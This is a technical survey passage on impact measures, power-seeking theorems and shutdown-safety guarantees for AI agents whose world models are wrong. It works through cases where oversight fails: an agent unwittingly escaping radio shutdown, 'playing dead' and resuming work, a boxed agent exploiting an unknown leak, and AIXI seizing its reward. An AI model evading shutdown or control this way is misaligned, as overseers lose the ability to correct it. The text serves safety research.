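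A successful search is easier to interpret than a failed one. If the agent's model is otherwise accurate, it gives a lower bound on the utility the agent can attain, and finding a new action can raise that bound but never lower it. The discovery does not give an upper bound, because there may be more actions to find.

An agent that doesn't know its list of actions is incomplete has no reason to search for more. Halpern and colleagues set this case aside because such an agent ignores the actions it is missing. An agent that knows its list is incomplete can assign some probability to there being another action, even if it can't describe that action. To include the action in an estimate of its power, the agent also needs to guess what the action would achieve, such as the seven outcomes above.

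This awareness covers only what the agent's search can find. Halpern and colleagues mention a new video-game player who thinks only of the arrow keys and does not know that eye movements also control the game. If exploring means trying combinations of keys, the probability of discovering eye movements is 0 on every attempt. For the same reason, the search cannot find influence that bypasses the agent's choice of action, such as the heat from its processor.

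### Advice from an expert

A teacher can make discovery much more likely. Rong and colleagues model a teacher as a fixed minimum probability of success on every attempt, so the sum of these probabilities grows at least in proportion to the number of attempts. Their robot found 180 useful actions when a person gave it hints, for example that the mirror image of a useful movement is probably useful too. They ran only one trial of each method, and bad hints made the robot do worse than a search without hints.

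Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, replace the explore action with a conversation between the agent and an expert. States consist of variables, such as whether it is raining, and the agent may start out unaware of some variables as well as some actions. The expert knows the true environment and is always right, but doesn't know what the agent believes. If the agent's performance falls short of the best policy's by more than a tolerance $\beta$, and the expert has not spoken for a while, the expert names an action, possibly new to the agent, that would have been better than the agent's last one.

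The agent discovers missing variables through contradictions. Suppose the expert recommends an umbrella over a sun hat one day and the hat over the umbrella the next. To an agent unaware of rain, the two days look the same, so the advice conflicts. The agent then asks which variable differed, and the expert names one. It asks a similar question when it gets different rewards in what appears to be the same state. The box-pushing agents described earlier received contradictory feedback for the same reason, but they had no way to ask about it.

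Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to $\beta$ or less, whatever it was aware of at the start, provided that every variable matters to the best policy in some situation. They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the smaller one, with 256 combinations of state and action, a robot fetches coffee and at first knows only how to move. In the larger one, a factory task with 774,144 combinations, the agent starts out aware of 4 of 14 actions and 1 of 14 variables. The agent learned optimal behaviour in both tasks, and learned faster when it kept what it already knew each time it discovered something new.

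The weakness of this method for estimating power is that the expert reveals only what the task requires. In the coffee task, an expert with a high tolerance never mentioned that the robot could pick up an umbrella, because doing so would have improved the robot's reward only slightly. If an AUP penalty included holding the umbrella as an auxiliary goal, the robot would still believe it could not achieve that goal. In *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (2019), a companion paper on one-step decisions, the expert deliberately suggests improvements that introduce as few new actions as possible.

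A less tolerant expert would not solve the problem, because the expert would still not mention an action that never helps with the task. In the desk example, the expert would have no reason to mention the terminal if the agent's job didn't involve it. To make the agent's AUP penalty correct, the expert would have to mention the terminal anyway, and the agent would then know how to use it.

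## What theorems about power say when the agent's model is wrong

A theorem about power can concern what an agent believes it can do or what it can really do. If the agent's model is correct, these are the same. If the model is wrong, most of the theorems about AUP and power-seeking still hold for what the agent believes it can do, because their proofs use only the model the agent plans with, but they no longer guarantee limits on what it can really do.

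### The impact budget

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the auxiliary set contains every computable utility function with values between 0 and 1. Turner's first theorem, "no free attainable utility", is that any action that makes the agent's own goal $u_A$ more or less attainable than doing nothing would also changes the attainable utility of at least one other function in the set. The agent therefore cannot make progress on its goal without a penalty.

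Turner's proof is based on which observations the action makes more likely, but there is a shorter one. The function $u_A/2$ is also in the set, and its attainable utility is always half that of $u_A$, so one changes whenever the other does. This also shows how weak the theorem is, since it sets no lower limit on the penalty and can fail for a small auxiliary set that lacks such a function. An agent that goes to the desk for a reward will incur some penalty, because other functions also reward being at the desk. But if the model leaves out the terminal, the terminal adds nothing to that penalty.

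A second result gives the agent a budget. The designer picks a small reference action, such as signalling a machine to make one paperclip, and the agent calculates that action's penalty, the ImpactUnit. The designer also chooses a number $N$ of units to allow. The agent scores a plan with actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ by

$$u_A-\sum_k\frac{\mathrm{Penalty}(a_k)}{N\cdot\mathrm{ImpactUnit}}.$$

Since $u_A$ is at most 1, any action with a scaled penalty above 1 scores below 0, while doing nothing scores at least 0. The agent therefore never chooses an action whose penalty exceeds $N$ units.

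This holds whatever the agent's model is, but the penalties are calculated from that model. Suppose the reference action changes average attainable utility by 0.01, both in the model and in reality, and $N$ is 10. The rule then excludes every action with a modelled penalty above 0.1. With the goals of the desk example, going to the desk has a true penalty of 7/30, or about 0.23, which is more than twice that limit. But its modelled penalty is 0, so the rule allows it.

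The unit can also be wrong. If the model estimates the reference action's penalty as 0.05 instead of 0.01, the same $N$ allows modelled penalties of up to 0.5. Turner suggests using the smallest non-zero penalty among 50 similar actions, and then the smallest unit the agent has ever calculated. This protects against an occasional overestimate, but not against an error that all the estimates share.

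Turner also suggests starting with a small $N$ and raising it slowly, so that the agent's impact never surprises the designers. This would help if the model halved an action's true penalty, because the agent could not take that action while $N$ was low. But an action with a modelled penalty of zero, as in the desk example, is within the budget at every $N$.

### The off-switch theorem

Turner applies the same reasoning to shutdown. After a shutdown, the agent receives no more observations and every utility function in the set has the value 0, so avoiding an expected shutdown incurs a large penalty. If the scaled penalty is above 1, the agent will not avoid shutdown, however much doing so would help it achieve its own goal. The penalty also gives the agent no new reason to shut itself down. If the agent already prefers doing nothing to blocking the switch or pressing it, adding the penalty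 does not change that preference, because doing nothing incurs no penalty.

In Turner's example, the agent stands in a row of three squares, and each of three auxiliary functions rewards being in one of the squares. $N$ is 1 and the ImpactUnit is 0.5. The agent expects a person to shut it down with probability 0.95. Its attainable utility for each function is 0.05 if it does nothing and 1 if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch therefore has a penalty of 0.95, or 1.9 after scaling, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Shutting itself down would have a scaled penalty of 0.1.

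If the agent assigns probability $p$ to shutdown, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is $2p$. In Turner's example, $p$ starts at 0.001, so the scaled penalty is a negligible 0.002. The person has to spend a turn taking out the switch before pressing it. When the agent sees this, it becomes nearly certain of a shutdown, the penalty rises to about 1.9, and the agent does not resist. The low prior does no harm here because it is not zero and the agent gets a warning.

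A missing hypothesis is different because the theorem covers only actions that the agent believes would prevent a shutdown. Suppose the off-switch works by radio, the agent's model has no radio signals, and the basement is out of range. In the model, going to the basement has no effect on shutdown, so the agent will go there for a small reward. The designers then can't switch it off, even though it isn't trying to escape.

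Turner also argues that the agent will not turn against its own plans, because it never expects its model to change in any particular direction. No Bayesian agent expects such a change, even if all its hypotheses are false, but someone who knows more than the agent can often predict the direction. If the agent gives the terminal hypothesis a probability of 0.01 and the terminal works, evidence will tend to raise its penalties, and it may abandon a job at the desk halfway through.

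### "Representation-agnostic" and "knowably low impact"

*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists properties that a good impact measure should have and ticks most of them as fulfilled, where a tick can mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". One of these properties is that the measure be representation-agnostic, which Turner defines as not depending on the agent's ontology (the kinds of things its model contains).

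AUP has this property in one sense. The 2018 penalty depends on the model only through the observations it predicts for each sequence of actions, so two models with entirely different variables give the same penalty if their predictions are the same. The designer also needn't list vases or oil spills. But a poorer model, such as one without variables for the terminal, makes different predictions and so can give a different penalty.

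The measure should also be knowably low impact, meaning that designers have a clear way to be confident, before switching the agent on, about the most impact it can have. The budget provides this for modelled impact. For true impact, the designers would also need to know how much the model could underrate a penalty, and neither $N$ nor the ImpactUnit provides that information.

Turner listed as an open question whether inaccurate models allow high impact in practice. He tentatively answered that this is not very likely, because an agent with a terrible model could hardly have a large impact unless someone put it near the means to do so. This is plausible for a model that is bad throughout, but the desk agent has a good model of everything except the terminal, and its job takes it to the terminal. An agent can also do damage without understanding how, like the truck that leaks oil.

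Turner also expected AUP to be less robust for less intelligent agents, because they would miss the connections between their abilities to achieve different goals, and to become fully robust somewhere below human level. Together, his two expectations imply that the danger lies in the middle range, where an agent can already have large effects but its model still has gaps. It is only a guess that the gaps stop mattering at some level, since a more capable agent also has more real routes to influence. Turner did not claim that AUP was ready for very advanced AI, and he listed the problem of agents embedded in their environments among its flaws.

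### The gridworld experiments

The 2018 planning agents had access to the simulator of their gridworlds, so these experiments, like the 2019 ones, did not test misspecification.

Turner and colleagues ran more thorough experiments in 2019 for *Conservative Agency*, using five tasks. The side effects to avoid were pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt to break, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The AUP planning agent avoided all five. An ordinary Q-learner caused the first three, and relative reachability failed on the off-switch and the vase. AUP worked with as few as five random auxiliary functions.

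A model-free version of AUP failed the off-switch task. Suppose an auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although an agent that kept doing nothing would soon be off. The planning agents dealt with this by simulating several steps of inaction, which requires a model. An agent without a model avoids model errors, but delayed effects like this one can escape the penalty.

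### Convergence under Q-learning

One theorem about AUP does concern the real environment. A tabular Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. After action $a$ takes it from $s$ to $s'$, it moves the entry for $(s,a)$ part of the way towards

$$R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{R_i}(s',a').$$

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, these entries converge to the true optimal values. Turner and colleagues deduce that the penalty converges too. If the agent has $n$ auxiliary functions and every entry is within $\varepsilon/2n$ of its limit, then each of the $n$ differences in the penalty is off by less than $\varepsilon/n$, so the whole penalty is off by less than $\varepsilon$. The AUP reward and its optimal values therefore converge.

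The penalty converges to its true value because the real environment, rather than a model, supplies each $s'$. But this holds only if there are finitely many states and actions, the no-op is one of the actions, and SCALE converges to a positive number. The learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while choosing the action it currently rates best more and more often.

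If the agent's list of actions omits the terminal's seven commands, the entries converge to the best values reachable without them. In the original desk example, the penalty for going to the desk would converge to zero instead of 7/30, and more training would not change it. The theorem also assumes that the table has a separate row for each state that matters. If two identical-looking doors share a row, the entry for trying the key depends on how often the agent has practised at each door, and the proof no longer applies.

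Even with a complete list of states and actions, the agent has to use the terminal many times before it can learn the right penalty for going to the desk. This was safe in the experiments because each gridworld reset after every episode. The learner explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its current best policy for 2,000 more. In the real world, an agent may get only one try at an irreversible action. Training in a simulator first avoids that risk, but the penalty then converges to its value in the simulator, which may lack the terminal.

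### The symmetry argument for power-seeking

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* uses a counting argument about what agents want to do. Suppose going left takes an agent to state $x$ forever, while going right lets it choose between $y$ and $z$ and stay there. If a reward function makes left better, $x$ has the highest reward. Swapping the rewards of $x$ and $y$ then gives $y$ the highest reward and makes right better. This swap pairs each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, left is better in two of the six arrangements and right in four.

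Turner and colleagues generalise this to "most" goals. They call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit, and a tendency holds for most goals if at least as many members of every orbit agree with it as disagree. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, then under some further conditions the action with more options is optimal for most goals and leads to states with more POWER. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward tends to end up in the larger of two similar sets of final situations, so it tends to avoid shutdown, which is a single situation with no way out. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is better than running into a ghost for most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the usual score.

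The proofs apply to any finite Markov decision process, including an agent's wrong model. They predict that an agent that plans optimally in such a model will tend towards modelled power. The table shows this for the desk example, assuming every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely. Each share is the proportion of goals for which going to the desk is strictly better than waiting.

| What the agent's model has at the desk | Share of goals in the model | Share of goals in reality |
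| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine outcomes | 7/9 | 7/9 |
| A, B and a single outcome in place of C to I | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| Only A and B | 0 | 7/9 |
| All nine outcomes, but the terminal is really disconnected | 7/9 | 0 |

An agent with the third model has no reason to go to the desk, and if walking there carries any penalty, it will stay away whatever its goal. An agent with the fourth model will go there for most goals but gain nothing. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that heads for the branch with fewer real options because it has not found the actions that open up the others.

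It is also not true by definition that agents tend to seek power. In one of their examples, a roundabout route leads to three final states and a direct route leads to two of them. The first step of the roundabout route has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but the direct route is optimal for two goals in three because it reaches its two states sooner. So even an agent with a perfect model can have good reason to take the option with less power.

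### Criticisms of the power-seeking theorems

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, summarises two philosophical objections. David Thorstad argued in 2024 that formal results of this kind do not show what they are supposed to show and do little to support worries about catastrophe. Dmitri Gallow accepted that some goals are useful for most purposes but did not count power among them.

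Turner and colleagues concede that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, since real tasks are often only partly observable and learned policies are rarely optimal. Another weakness is that the theorems count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, while designers choose reward functions with care. Turner and colleagues reply that designers may still struggle to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

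Tarsney adds that the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and environments, and replaces them with a more general argument. In it, an agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the position with more power, as long as the random process favours no outcome, excludes no utility function and almost never produces indifference to everything.

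However, no ranking by power covers every pair of positions. Suppose there are four outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them and get each of the others with probability 1/3. A second position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 prefers the first position, which has an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position attracts more agents depends on what kinds of goals are common. Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which almost any goal makes attractive.

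When the agent's model is wrong, the result depends on whether the agent believes it has such a chance. The proofs compare the lotteries an agent expects, so an agent may take real risks for power that does not exist. Suppose the agent's best outcome after waiting is worth 2/3, and its model wrongly predicts one worth 9/10 at the desk. To reach the desk, the agent would accept up to about a 26% chance of an outcome worth 0.

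Tarsney's argument for seeking information has a similar limit. Free information never reduces the set of lotteries, because an agent can always ignore it, but this guarantee holds only under the agent's own probabilities. For example, suppose the agent that thinks a fair coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time is offered a bet that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the next toss is heads. Before watching any tosses, the agent gives heads a probability of 0.5 and rightly declines. After seeing three more heads than tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.67 and accepts, with a true expected loss of 0.1. The agent expected the information to help, but it can only do harm here because the bet is a losing one whatever the earlier tosses were.

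### An agent with no use for outside power

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove their agent's reason for seeking power instead of limiting its power. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. It maximises reward only within the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent has therefore already received all the rewards it is maximising by the time its actions can affect the outside world.

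This works only if the agent believes it. Cohen and colleagues describe a misleading hypothesis that the agent might hold instead, in which the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator types. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all past data equally well. But an agent that believed the reward was the stored number might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change it.

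The prior is meant to rule out such hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program with $\ell$ cells of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A program that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the current episode's rewards do not depend on outside events that the current actions cause. They prove that, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The theorem does not bound the number of episodes this takes.

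The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The true environment is in the agent's model class. (A related theorem, that the agent eventually earns at least as much as a human mentor who sometimes takes over, also requires the mentor's true policy to be in a class of policies.)
- Every model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one, with probability 1.
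- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption is essential. Suppose a false hypothesis needs two more memory cells than the true one and is otherwise equally probable. With $\beta$ at 0.01, its prior weight is 10,000 times smaller. If the true environment is in the class, the chance that the evidence ever favours the false hypothesis by a factor of 10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000, however long the agent runs. If the true environment is missing, the agent compares only false hypotheses, and the one that needs more memory may predict better. If its average advantage in logarithmic loss is 0.01 per observation, it overcomes the factor of 10,000 after about 920 observations. Reducing $\beta$ to one in a million only delays this to about 2,800.

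For the second assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at agents on a public leaderboard for game-like test environments. Memory use rose with the size of the environment among agents that performed above the median. They present this as a proof of concept, but it is weak support because it doesn't measure how much memory a model needs to be accurate without being benign.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps the assumption that the model class contains the true environment. It notes that this makes the agent extremely impractical, because the agent has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The paper also contrasts BoMAI, which needs an accurate model to be safe, with AIXI, which an accurate model makes dangerous. Once AIXI learned that its reward depended on which key a person pressed, it would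 take control of the reward if it could.

It also requires the designers to be right about the room, which Cohen and colleagues designed to block all known ways for information to travel. If information could travel in some unknown way, outside events that the agent caused could affect its rewards before the episode ended. The true environment would then not be benign, and the assumption about memory would be false, because it would require the true model to need more memory than itself. An agent that learned the true model would find the leak and have a reason to use it.

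## Guarantees that hold when the model is close to the truth

Most of the guarantees so far need a correct model, or at least a model class that contains the true environment. For a real agent, it would be more useful to know that a small error in the model causes only a small error in measured power. Several theorems have this form, but their definitions of a small error differ. The definition determines whether a theorem still applies when the model omits a route to influence.

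### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares two MDPs with the same states and actions, in this case the real environment, with transition function $T$, and the agent's model, with transition function $\hat T$. Suppose both have the same rewards, all between 0 and 1.

For each state and action, the L1 distance between the model and the true environment is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between their probabilities. It is 0 if the model is right and 2 if the model gives probability zero to everything that can happen. Half of it is the share of probability that would have to move between next states to make the model right. Let $e$ be the largest L1 distance for any state and action.

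Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the standard proof. For any policy $\pi$, subtracting the equation for its value in the model from the one for its real value gives

$$V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl(T^\pi-\hat T^\pi\bigr)(s'\mid s)\,V^\pi(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T^\pi(s'\mid s)\bigl(V^\pi(s')-\hat V^\pi(s')\bigr).$$

All values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $e/2$ of the probability from the best state to the worst therefore changes the first sum by at most $e/2(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is an average of later errors, so it is at most the largest error for any state, $D$. Hence $D\le \gamma e/2(1-\gamma)+\gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the lemma:

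$$\bigl|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma e}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound holds for every policy, including the best one, so it also holds for attainable utility. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.001$, the error is at most 4.95, and the highest possible value is 100. POWER multiplies by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, so its error is at most $e/(2(1-\gamma))$, which is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

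The AUP penalty compares two attainable utilities, and the errors in them can go in opposite directions, so the bound on the penalty's error is 9.9 for a single auxiliary function. A designer who knew $e$ could add 9.9 per function to the modelled penalty and be sure that the total was not below the true penalty. Suppose the agent in the desk example collects its outcome's value at every step. The true average penalty for going to the desk is then about 23. A model that included the terminal and had $e=0.001$ would give at least 13, and adding 9.9 would raise that to at least the true figure. But the designer would also have to add 9.9 to the penalty for harmless actions, which would make the agent overcautious.

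Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that plans optimally in its model falls short of the best policy in the real environment by at most twice the lemma's bound, which is again 9.9 here. The agent would then achieve close to the most it could.

### A wrong transition and a missing action

The standard proof is wasteful when $e$ is large, because it counts more probability as misplaced at every step, even after all of it is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions over states still overlap. At least a share $(1-e/2)^t$ of the probability is still in the right place after $t$ steps, which leads to the bound

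$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e/2)}.$$

| Largest L1 distance e | Simulation lemma, γ = 0.99 | Lobel and Parr's bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 2 | 9,900 | 99 |

No general bound based on $e$ alone can be tighter than Lobel and Parr's, because they give an example that reaches it exactly. In their example, the agent actually stays in a state with reward 1 forever, while the model predicts a small chance at each step of dropping to a state with reward 0.

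Because $e$ is a maximum over all states and actions, a model with a million correct transitions and one that is completely wrong has $e=2$. The original bound is then 99 times the largest possible value. The improved bound is 99, which guarantees only that the model gets the first reward right. If the agent's model includes the terminal's commands but wrongly predicts that they do nothing, neither bound usefully limits the error.

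A wrong transition matters less when it is far away. If the agent needs at least 500 steps to reach it, the rewards after it are worth at most $0.99^{500}\times 100$, or about 0.66. But the desk may be only one step away, which raises this bound to 99.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on learned world models, uses a similar argument for simulations of $H$ steps. It bounds the misplaced probability at the end of the simulation by $H$ times the error per step, or by 1 if that is smaller. If each step misplaces 0.0005 of the probability, the bound reaches 1 after 2,000 steps. A predictor that estimates values directly, without simulating the steps, avoids the factor $H$, and the option it rates highest is worse than the best option by at most twice the predictor's largest error. For a measure of power, however, that largest error is unknown.

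Omitting an action from the model does not increase $e$. Suppose the model lacks the terminal's seven commands but is right about everything else. The L1 distance is 0 for every action the model shares with the real environment, so the lemma gives an error of 0. This is correct for policies that use only those actions, but the model still underestimates attainable utility at the desk. The lemma has no term for this difference because it assumes a single list of actions. A designer could add the seven commands to the model as actions that do nothing, but $e$ would then be 2.

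### Comparing environments with different states

The simulation lemma also needs the same list of states in both MDPs. Bisimulation removes this requirement by comparing how states behave. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, considered this too strict, because a tiny difference in one reward makes two states count as different even if their values are almost equal. They replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In one common scaling it is

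$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Bigl[(1-\gamma)\,\bigl|R(s,a)-R(s',a)\bigr|+\gamma\,W_d\bigl(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T(\cdot\mid s',a)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. Turning one into the other means moving probability between states, and $W_d$ is the smallest possible total of each share moved times the distance $d$ it moves. Because $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, one computes it by setting all distances to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until they converge. For example, two inescapable states with rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.1 apart. The attainable utilities of two states differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$.

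Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, interpret bisimulation distances as games. A challenger picks an action in one of the two states. A matcher picks an action in the other state and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger wins the difference in rewards, and play continues from the next pair of states. The distance is the total the challenger can win. The matcher must pick the same action as the challenger in the original metric, but may pick whichever action matches best in the "lax" version.

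One can compare whole environments in the same way. The distance between two MDPs is the largest distance from any state in either one to the most similar state in the other. A model with fewer states than reality can therefore still be close to it, as long as each real state has a close counterpart in the model.

For measures of power, the main limitation is that $d$ depends on the reward function. If outcomes A to I all have the same reward, a desk with a terminal is at distance 0 from a desk without one. If only C has a reward, the two desks are as far apart as possible. An environment that is close to the model for the agent's task may therefore be far from it for an auxiliary goal. A designer would have to check the distance for every function in the AUP penalty and every goal that POWER averages over.

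The original definition also takes a maximum over one set of actions, so it cannot compare a model that lacks an action with an environment that has it. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the lax version to MDPs with different actions by matching each action to the most similar one in the other MDP. It proves that attainable utilities in the two MDPs still differ by no more than the distance. A missing action adds nothing to the distance if another action has the same effect, but adds a lot if it is the only way to reach C and C is the goal. When the states and actions are the same, the new distance is never larger than the simulation lemma's bound.

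This removes the gap in the definition, but someone still has to know what the missing action does in order to compute the distance.

### When near-optimal agents still shut down

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) uses the distance between MDPs to study whether agents that shut down in a known environment will also do so in a similar one. Its result concerns one known reward function, unlike the power-seeking theorems, which concern what most goals favour.

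In this setting, some states are safe, for example because the agent is off, and the agent can't leave them. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value from every starting state is less than $\varepsilon$ below that of the best policy. An MDP is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe if every $\varepsilon$-optimal policy reaches a safe state within $N$ steps on average, wherever it starts.

By the theorem, for every $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe MDP there is some $\delta>0$ such that any new MDP less than $\delta$ away from it is $(N+1,\varepsilon/2)$-safe, provided the new MDP's safe states are isolated. This means that every other state in the new MDP is more than $\sqrt\delta$ away from every safe state. If $\delta$ is 0.0001, for example, the two MDPs must be less than 0.0001 apart, and every unsafe state must be more than 0.01 away from every safe one.

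The proof has four main steps:

1. Merge all states of the known MDP that are at distance 0 from each other.
2. Choose $\delta$ so small that each state of the new MDP has exactly one close counterpart among the merged states.
3. Show that the transition probabilities are close. States that don't correspond are at least about $\sqrt\delta$ apart, so moving a share $p$ of probability to a wrong state costs about $p\sqrt\delta$. The total cost is at most about $\delta$, so $p$ is at most about $\sqrt\delta$.
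4. Use the fact that the expected time to shutdown changes continuously with these probabilities. If $\delta$ is small enough, it rises by at most one step.

A policy that is close to optimal in the new MDP is also close to optimal in the old one, so the original safety guarantee applies to it.

The theorem concerns policies that earn close to the maximum reward in the new environment, whatever the agent believes. An agent whose model omits something important may not be near-optimal there. If the simulation lemma shows that the agent's loss is below $\varepsilon/2$, the two results can be used together, but this again requires the agent's model to have the right actions.

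Gunter and colleagues suggest representing an agent's uncertainty about its environment as uncertainty about which of many candidate MDPs it is in. They note that this requires the true MDP to be one of the candidates, which is the realizability assumption again.

### Playing dead

The theorem is false without isolation. Gunter and colleagues show this with an agent that appears to shut down and later resumes work. They compare this behavior to "playing dead", which researchers have observed in digital organisms in evolution experiments.

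Their construction starts with a safe MDP that has a single shutdown state, where the reward is 0 forever. They add a state that looks almost the same. In it, the agent can take an action that earns a tiny reward $\delta$ and has probability $\delta$ of returning it to an ordinary state with positive value. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. Every transition that led to the real shutdown state now leads to the near-copy.

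With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the near-copy is within about 0.0001 of real shutdown. An agent that keeps trying to leave stays in the near-copy for a million steps on average, then goes back to work and never reaches the real shutdown state. Making $\delta$ smaller brings the two MDPs arbitrarily close together but does not change this outcome.

The distance is small because the metric discounts the future, so a return to work a million steps away has almost no weight. Time to shutdown is not discounted. In the undiscounted version of the metric that Zurek and colleagues define, the distance between the near-copy and real shutdown can be infinite, because the agent can return to work and earn rewards repeatedly.

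The example is weaker as evidence about what agents would choose, because all routes to real shutdown now lead to the copy, so no policy can shut down. Suppose instead that the agent could choose between real shutdown and the copy, and that each return to work from the copy was worth about 1. Choosing the copy would then be worth only about 0.0002 more than shutting down. An optimal agent would choose the copy, while one that sometimes gave up 0.001 in value might choose either. The safety guarantee would still fail, because it has to hold for every near-optimal policy.

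The isolation condition concerns the real environment, so it is hard to check with a misspecified model. Suppose a computer has a timer that occasionally restarts it, and the designers' model leaves the timer out. In the model, "off" is permanent and nothing resembles it, so the condition appears to hold. The designers would have to know about the timer to check whether it actually does.

Gunter and colleagues list further caveats:

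- The permitted $\delta$ may be extremely small, and the theorem does not give its size.
- Computing the distance is expensive. For two MDPs with 1,000 states each, the worst-case cost is on the order of $10^{16}$ operations per action for each round of the calculation.
- An agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any MDP safe in this sense, with $N$ equal to one million.
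- The distance changes if one of the two reward functions is rescaled, although rescaling does not affect which policies are best.

The third point matters most for power, since an agent could gain a lot of influence in a million steps.

### Fixed policies such as language models

Gunter and colleagues have a second theorem for agents whose policy is already fixed and need not be near-optimal for any reward function. It is intended for language models. A state consists of an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the input inside the model, and facts about the world that the model can't observe. An action is a token, a piece of text that the model outputs. Safety is now the probability of eventually reaching a safe state.

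The theorem concerns small changes to the environment, which may shift the embeddings or the transition probabilities. It limits how fast the probability of shutdown can fall. For small enough changes, the fall is at most the size of the change times

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)\times(\text{number of safe states}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix among the states from which shutdown is possible but has not yet happened. Roughly, $\lambda$ measures how slowly the agent leaves these states. If it leaves with probability 0.01 at each step, $\lambda$ is 0.99, and with one safe state the factor is 10,100. A change of size one in a million could then reduce the probability of shutdown by at most about 0.01. The probability can also suddenly rise, for instance if a new transition lets an agent out of a loop and into shutdown.

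This theorem needs no isolation condition because it compares transitions state by state. If a transition that leads to shutdown with probability 1 is redirected to a near-copy of shutdown, two probabilities change by 1 each, which is a large change however similar the two states are.

The result depends only on what the agent does, which is an advantage when the agent's own model may be wrong. Testers can estimate the probability of shutdown by running the system many times. But the comparison assumes that the states and actions are the same before and after the change, so adding a terminal that exists only in deployment does not count as a small change.

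The measure of size also grows quickly with the number of states. Suppose there are a million states, each embedding shifts by only $10^{-9}$, and the action probabilities change at a rate of at most 1 as the embedding moves. Gunter and colleagues' formula then gives a change of size 500, far too large for a useful bound. They expect more capable models to add to the problem by being better at telling tests from deployment, which would move the embeddings for the two further apart. Testers can at least measure this distance.

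### Learning values from approximate features

In a large environment, an agent can't store a separate value for every state-action pair, so it often describes each pair by $d$ numbers, called features, and estimates the pair's value as a weighted sum of them. Suppose some choice of weights gives every value to within a small error $e$. One might expect the agent to learn values about that accurately from a reasonable amount of data.

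Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this can fail. In their example, the agent makes a series of left-or-right choices in a tree, and only one final state has a reward. If the terminal had a 30-digit binary password, there would be $2^{30}$ possibilities, about a billion, and finding the right one would take more than 500 million attempts on average.

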